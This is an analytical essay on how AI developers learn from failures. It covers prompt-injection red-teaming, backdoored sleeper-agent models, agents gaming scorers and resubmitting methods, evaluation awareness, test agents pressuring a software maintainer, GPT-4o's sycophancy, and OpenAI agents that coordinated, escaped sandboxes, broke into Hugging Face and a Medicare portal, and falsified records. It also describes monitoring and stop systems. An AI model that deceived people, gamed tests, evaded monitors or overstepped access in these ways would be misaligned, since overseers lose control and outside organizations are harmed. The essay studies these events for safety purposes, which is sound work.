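AI developers use red teams, people or programs assigned to make a model fail so that the developer finds its weaknesses first. OpenAI has an automated attacker called GPT-Red. One kind of attack hides instructions in a document or web page to get a model to follow them instead of the user's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used such attacks to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In OpenAI's own tests, its defense against hidden instructions succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%.

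An attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would get past a defense that stops 99.79% of attacks about 3% of the time. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of attacks differed, so the 3% and 8.5% figures aren't strictly comparable, but Gray Swan's is probably a better guide to attacks that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

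OpenAI has also turned a real failure into a test it can repeat. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then gave models very difficult hacking tasks and placed a forbidden but easier target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off and its reasoning set to maximum, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on this trap, but warns that a test with two planted targets is limited evidence about other situations.

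A red team can show that a model misbehaves without showing why. To make the cause clearer, some researchers train a model to misbehave in a way they have chosen. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, and one method taught the models to recognize their cue more accurately. Because the researchers had created the fault, they could test for it directly instead of assuming from good behavior that it was gone.

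They could also repeat the experiment cheaply, and nobody had to use the faulty code. But a fault that researchers put in may be easier or harder to remove than one that develops by itself.

A quicker option is to tell an ordinary model to misbehave. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, the model could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect this. But this is only weak evidence of how often Astra would do so unasked.

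### An automated search for remedies

Ordinary models also have many faults that nobody introduced on purpose. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and others published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for ways to reduce ten of them. These included deception, social bias, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and agreeing with users who are wrong.

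For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to retrain a small, publicly available model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then read the others' results and try again, for up to 48 hours. On each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

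Share achieved = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% scores 0.5 because it has made half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the scores from the three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on two tests and ignoring a third. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

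For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents tried to improve on only one test, the results didn't generalize. Varied tests seem to have helped the agents much as varied accidents helped some airlines.

There was also some evidence of vicarious learning, with agents learning from one another's results. In runs aimed at excessive agreement with users, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents could no longer read those results. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat the drop as suggestive.

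They also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and proposed remedies for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods differed only by luck, the best score would still be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

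Some agents tried to exploit that luck. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score. Others tried to imitate the tests in their training data or mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that the researchers reported as best came from these cheating attempts.

This is close to an ideal series of small losses. Each failed attempt took half an hour on one machine, and the next could begin right away. The agents usually didn't learn why a model misbehaved, but they could see which training methods helped because they compared each trained model with the untrained one.

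The approach works only for failures that people already know about and can measure quickly. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no tests, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that when the quality of research is hard to judge, automated researchers could produce convincing work with a systematic error that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust a system they should not.

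### Models that notice the test

An AI model may be able to behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested, which a Netflix server can't do. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces how it grew during one experimental stretch of training for o3, a model the company released in 2025. Researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before acting in tests of whether it would behave well. The share of cases in which it recognized such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

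The training at that stage aimed to make the model more capable and did not include these tests. Longer reasoning didn't explain why the model thought more about graders and oversight in general, since this also increased in a test where its reasoning stayed about the same length. OpenAI suggests that thinking about how its work will be graded may help a model get high scores, in which case more training could encourage this habit.

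Awareness of oversight doesn't always make a model behave well. In several of the tests, o3 thought more about oversight but misbehaved as often as before. The results of a test that put the model under pressure to falsify records are harder to interpret. Between the end of this stretch of training and the model's release, falsification and other misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest, or learned not to write down its thoughts about being watched. OpenAI was still trying to find out which, and a developer who assumed the first explanation could be learning superstitiously.

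OpenAI's figures for Astra are from September 2026. In a simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at one of Astra's higher reasoning settings and 50.6% at the maximum. OpenAI tested o3 differently, so the numbers don't show a steady trend.

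How much test awareness distorts the results depends on how often the model recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests at random, testers will see misbehavior in 1% of runs, half the real rate. If it recognizes 99%, they will see misbehavior in 0.02% of runs, or one in 5,000. Awareness at the level Apollo found would not make a test worthless if the model recognized tests at random, but it may well recognize them most often when the temptation to misbehave is most obvious.

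Testers can try to correct for this by excluding the runs in which a model mentions being tested. When OpenAI did this in its simulation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags for misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% in the full comparison. That is reassuring only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there.

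Apollo was more cautious than OpenAI about what the tests showed. In one of its simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

### Tests that reach the real world

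A more realistic test is harder to recognize as a test, but it can also do more damage. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

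AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs involving seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

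The institute found no evidence of real harm, and it points out that the agents didn't escape, because the institute itself had given them internet access. It also says that in several cases the agents' attempts failed only because a person was alert. The published explanation was still the institute's own, and METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, was due to review the incident.

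The unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These figures aren't reliable estimates of how often the models would misbehave. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe the task was impossible without breaking the rules. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent.

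Netflix uses most of the precautions that AISI's test lacked. Its platform checks for harm every second and limits how many users an experiment can reach. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and no firm limit on whom they could contact. The out-of-bounds behavior began on July 25, and general security monitoring did not detect it until July 28. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

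AISI had accepted the risk of internet access when models were less capable, and it admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as they improved. This is a little like the normalization of deviance at NASA, although AISI hadn't seen repeated damage beforehand. It has since promised tighter network controls, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Other AI developers have also found misconfigured tests that let agents reach real systems.

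The institute then built a safer version of the same situation to test Astra. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could affect anyone. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The test provided a useful lesson about writing instructions with little loss, and testers can repeat it with every new model.

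But Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. It may have attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. OpenAI's system card gives a reason not to rely on that explanation: in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond what their testers had allowed.

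## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users in April 2025

AI developers also learn from failures that nobody planned. Few AI failures have come closer to being a good small loss than the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and praised them whether or not they deserved it. Users complained at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then explained in some detail what it had got wrong.

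### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the start of the release to April 24. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the early complaints in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". CTV News reported that ChatGPT compared another user to "serious thinkers" for asking about the Beatles. Some of these users were joking, but ChatGPT also praised people who said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

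On Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that recent updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives in every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version, from late March, was also flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. At least one user had complained about ChatGPT's new tone in March, but there was no outcry, apparently because the failure was too small. If the April update had flattered people a little less, OpenAI might well have kept it too.

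### The cause OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's explanation changed during the week. On Monday one of its model designers blamed the system prompt, according to VentureBeat (2025). On Tuesday OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave its fullest explanation on Friday, May 2, describing how several changes to the model's training had combined.

During this training, the model writes answers to prompts, and a set of reward signals rates them. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals reward different things, such as being correct, being safe or pleasing users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how memory and more recent data were used. OpenAI thought these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

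A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the user-approval signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. The main signal starts with 90% of the weight, and each of three changes shifts 12 percentage points to user approval.

| Changes made | Weight of main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
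|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| One | 78% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Two | 66% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Three | 54% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Training favors flattery over the honest answer only when all three changes are combined, so a developer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it said that each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself.

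The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment". Restoring the old version showed that the update had made the flattery worse, but not which change was responsible. To find out, OpenAI could have trained several versions of the model, leaving a different change out of each. Its published account doesn't include such an experiment. The new thumbs-up signal also can't fully explain the flattery, because the March version flattered users before OpenAI added the signal.

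### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

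Like the training, the A/B test had the weakness of counting users' approval as a sign of quality. It also tested the whole update at once, so users may have liked the model's improved abilities rather than the flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. In its experiment with 1,500 participants, people rated a chatbot instructed to be extra sycophantic slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one.

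OpenAI says that some expert testers who talked to the model thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, although they hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel specifically about the model's sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good test results, and later said that this was the wrong call.

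NASA's managers had also overruled specialists when photo analysts wanted to declare the 2002 foam strike an anomaly. In both cases people voiced their doubts, but decision-makers gave more weight to a reassuring record.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the two accounts, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other tests, and give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. It also promised to let some volunteers try updates early, offer a choice of personalities, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good.

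OpenAI kept at least some of these promises. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, included a sycophancy test, and customers could choose among personalities by that autumn. By 2026 the company was also testing new models on past ChatGPT conversations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI replaced the last answer in each conversation with one from the new model and looked for policy violations. OpenAI estimated that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

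That method could also detect flattery, but the card's section on model safety doesn't report a flattery score. The blogger thezvi objected in *GPT 5.5*, a post about an earlier model, that OpenAI's mental health tests check whether an answer broke the rules, not whether it helped the person. An answer that follows all the rules can still encourage someone in a foolish plan.

It is harder to check whether OpenAI would now block a release because testers felt uneasy. By September 2026, OpenAI required its most capable models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely. But it introduced that requirement after the Hugging Face break-in, so the flattery may have had little influence on that decision.

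### Whether later models flatter less

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. On its sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and a version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less often than the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

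OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This addresses the problem directly, but if the same kind of grader produced these figures, the model may partly have learned how to score well with that grader.

Independent studies are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because the trend covers all eight companies and a model can stop praising users effusively while still favoring arguments for what they already want to do.

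Longer conversations bring out more of the problem. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had an AI model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns. This table gives the share of 100 false beliefs that each commercial model ended up endorsing:

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
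| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

OpenAI's model did best, but it still gave in on most of the questions. The figures include a few cases in which a model was wrong from the start, and Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge. When Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, they often found the correct answer there even though the model gave the user a different one. So at least some of these models gave in without being persuaded.

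A low flattery score isn't always good, either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that seem less sycophantic also tend to change their answers less readily when given other information. A developer who measures only flattery could end up with a model that doesn't change its answers when it should.

### How good a small loss it was

Feedback on the flattery itself was clear and fast. Millions of people could see the problem in a single answer, and OpenAI decided to withdraw the update after only about three days. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account of the incident to a good report on a technical outage. By publishing its mistakes, the company also gave other developers a chance to learn from them.

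The effects on vulnerable people took much longer to appear. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. But OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. These cases aren't limited to the few days of the April update, and nobody knows how many would have happened without flattery.

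An A/B test would probably not detect such harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 10,000 users would contain about seven such users. Even if an update raised the number to ten, OpenAI couldn't tell the increase from chance. The people affected might also return to ChatGPT more often than other users, and the company would have counted their return as a success.

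The stakes were therefore modest for OpenAI but not necessarily for its users. It could restore the old model, but it couldn't undo the conversations people had already had. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI released the update to all of them within two days. Netflix's experiments put far fewer users at risk. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, on average, talking to an ordinary, moderately sycophantic chatbot made people's decisions slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. But that average is weak evidence about how a chatbot affects someone who is losing touch with reality.

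The testers lacked the power to stop the release. Their objections suggest that psychological safety wasn't the main problem, at least within their team. Whether they would have that power now depends partly on how much OpenAI wants people to use ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Drug companies also drifted back toward their old priorities after serious errors.

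The lesson applies best to other faults that users dislike and can notice. It may do little to help a developer find a fault that users enjoy or that appears only after weeks of conversation.

### Intelligent, preventable or complex

One could argue that the update was an intelligent failure in Edmondson's sense, because OpenAI was trying to make ChatGPT more useful, couldn't fully predict how the changes would combine, and tried the update on a small group first. But that trial appeared to succeed, and the failure came when OpenAI released the update to everyone. The full release was neither a planned test of sycophancy nor as small as possible.

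The case for calling it preventable is stronger. A researcher had warned about sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged the behavior, and its testers had doubts about this version. But training a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people was unfamiliar work, and one competitor's test wasn't yet standard practice.

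If OpenAI's explanation is right, the model's sycophancy was probably a complex failure, because it came from several changes that had each looked harmless. The decision to release the model, which relied on a misleading A/B result and lacked a needed test, was a preventable failure.

The two parts need different remedies. A sycophancy test should stop OpenAI from releasing the same fault again. To catch a different fault caused by a new combination of changes, OpenAI also has to test the finished model broadly and be willing to delay a release when experienced testers dislike something they can't yet measure.

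## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026

The failures that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face happened inside OpenAI's training and testing systems, where only its staff and monitoring software could detect them. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, noticed GPT-4o's flattery at once.

From July 11 to 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety research organizations. In the seven weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of similar behavior three times.

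### Messages between isolated agents

OpenAI runs these agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that control what the agents can reach. Many agents could still use an internal library of software packages, because programming tasks often need such packages. OpenAI gave many of the agents the same login.

On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agent tried to get online through the package library and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for a different task left a note in the library asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, using the library as a message board. The shared login gave them access, so they didn't have to break into anything.

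By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the library's software to reach the internet, helped by information on the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't identify the team or say what it concluded or whether it told anyone who could have stopped the training. Agents kept using the library to communicate for almost six more weeks.

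### The alert on June 27

On June 26, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package library. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The next day, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the library to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

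OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. The activity may have looked normal, since hacking is expected in a hacking test. It had also done no obvious harm, and people often find a near miss reassuring, as NASA's managers did with falling foam. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so the decision may have been more reasonable than it looks now. But OpenAI meant to keep these agents apart, and the responders had just learned that the agents were communicating with one another.

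### A repair that left the behavior in place

The agents used the library so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. This time the responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the library. They took it offline. By July 6 they had brought up a new copy, removed the shared login, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and told the software's maker about the flaw. As a response to a security flaw, this was quick and fairly thorough. OpenAI let the tests resume on July 7.

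Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, about three hours after the first agents in Wijk and colleagues' data started running. The new library contained none of the old messages, but by that afternoon agents had found another way to leave messages in it. That evening, an agent that hadn't seen these messages started a separate message board, which became the main one.

The repair had closed one route, but agents still had reason to look for others because some of their tasks were still impossible and they had a long time to work on them. The main model may also have learned the habit of looking for routes during training, since it was being trained while agents were using the first message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

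Responders at OpenAI identified the message board on June 27. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it in early July, or understand what the agents' communication meant.

| Warning sign | Who noticed it | What they concluded or did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and forbidden internet access, about May 26 | An internal team | OpenAI doesn't say | 46 |
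| Network scanning, June 27 | On-call responders | Traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue | 14 |
| Crash of the package library, July 4–5 | Incident responders | Found a takeover of the library and rebuilt it | 6 |

The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study fixed the immediate problem and told nobody. OpenAI's responders did more: they tried to prevent a recurrence and warned the software's maker. But they mistakenly treated the problem as only a flaw in the library, when the models' behavior was also at fault. OpenAI now admits that such behavior doesn't fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

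### Nine days before OpenAI recognized its own agents

The agents looked to Hugging Face for material related to their test. On July 10 they found Hugging Face users' working logins already exposed on the internet, and the next day they began breaking into the company's servers. They ran their own code in 41 server processes and downloaded four private collections of source code. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 joined the attack.

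Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 1:30 a.m. on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably ended them. OpenAI didn't knowingly stop any of the agents. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

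On July 19, another alert led responders to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in. OpenAI's monitoring had led it to its own agents, but not until nine days after the break-in began, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's findings to connect the agents to the break-in.

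That same day, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a more successful response. A model trained for long tasks had misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring before it restored limited access. This is how iterative alignment should work. One reason it worked better in this case may be that OpenAI had monitored the agents its employees used for coding more closely than research tests such as ExploitGym.

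### Why OpenAI thinks it happened

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that led them away from their assigned goals. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason longer.

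Training had rewarded similar behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training system rewarded the result. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time. OpenAI later searched its records and found that both cheating and this kind of probing had increased during training.

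Dahlin and colleagues would call these spurious successes, because bad work led to a good result. They were also small failures that OpenAI could have learned from. But the training system scored the results automatically and reinforced whatever had produced them, so the model had learned to cheat before anyone at OpenAI checked how it was getting its answers.

The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's claim that the combination is rare is less convincing. The company says it can't easily remove every impossible task from large training runs, and it wants its models to be persistent. The problem also isn't limited to one test. METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

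Researchers could test the explanation by giving the same model only solvable tasks and seeing whether it still looked for a way out. OpenAI stopped running the main model on July 25, which was prudent but makes this experiment harder. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in its products could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results suggest an easy precaution, but they don't explain where the tendency came from.

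### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks pushed the agents toward cheating and that long running times let them organize ambitious projects. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in learning how OpenAI scored the test.

Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that a second check would disqualify any agent that hadn't found its answer in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have achieved perfect scores without breaking into Hugging Face.

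This disagreement affects the choice of remedy. If the agents were trying to get solutions, OpenAI could reduce the incentive by making solutions inaccessible. That would do much less to deter agents trying to deceive a scorer, and a stricter scorer might give them more reason to investigate how it works.

The missing check also makes ExploitGym's results harder to interpret. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, yet models have produced correct answers to 78% of the tasks. Either the estimate is too high or the models found some of the correct answers by another method. In the second case, OpenAI was getting poor feedback about its models' abilities as well as their behavior.

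Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed an unusual amount of material, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from July 7 or later. The agreed scope excluded the models' training, the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13 and the company's response. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May and why the test continued in June.

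The investigators also couldn't run the main model. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors and expect they missed others. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data.

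### The Medicare portal

After the break-in, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and tests for similar behavior. By August 11 it had found a case from June 18, more than three weeks before the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. It uses local dates, which are sometimes a day later.

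OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

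The incident is further evidence that the Hugging Face attack wasn't isolated. This agent was doing ordinary research rather than a hacking test, and it still found a way around the blocks when it couldn't get the information it was looking for. If OpenAI had noticed it in June, it would have had a clear example of an agent breaking into a real organization's computer before the larger attack.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its suspicions the day it formed them, but it took another four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare case. Its email arrived on September 10 in an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The Australian agency didn't see it until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government's own systems had also failed to detect the breach.

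OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying Sam Altman had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". OpenAI's wish for a complete account is understandable, but by waiting for one, the company put its interest in explaining the incident ahead of Australia's interest in fixing its portal.

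### Faster alarms and a slow stop

Besides rebuilding the package library after July 20, OpenAI removed it from its research sandboxes, shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack, and paused research work in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

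OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. After one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

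The new arrangements were tested on September 20, when an agent in training got past OpenAI's network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA* reports that staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to stop the experiment. If this was one of the most serious alerts, they should have paused the experiment after about 45 minutes under OpenAI's rule. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, notes that the incident came as American lawmakers were calling for AI "kill switches".

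| Incident | Time before OpenAI noticed or recognized it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June 18 | About 54 days | OpenAI told Australia about 29 days later |
| Hugging Face, July 11 | 9 days | OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day |
| Outside chatbot, September 20 | About 15 minutes | OpenAI stopped the experiment after 2.5 hours in total |

In November, OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room that can stop a research job within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing more output. Once someone cancels a job, the software refuses all further requests from it. The software also refuses every request while Control Room is down, so an agent can't escape control by disabling it.

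The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order to stop. If staff spend two hours deciding whether to give that order, the system saves very little time. OpenAI says its monitoring model can stop the most serious cases without waiting for a person, which could remove much of that delay. But Control Room wouldn't have helped on June 27, when on-call staff knew about the agents' activity and chose to let the test continue. Clubic notes that no independent organization has published a check of the system.

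### Which conditions for learning improved

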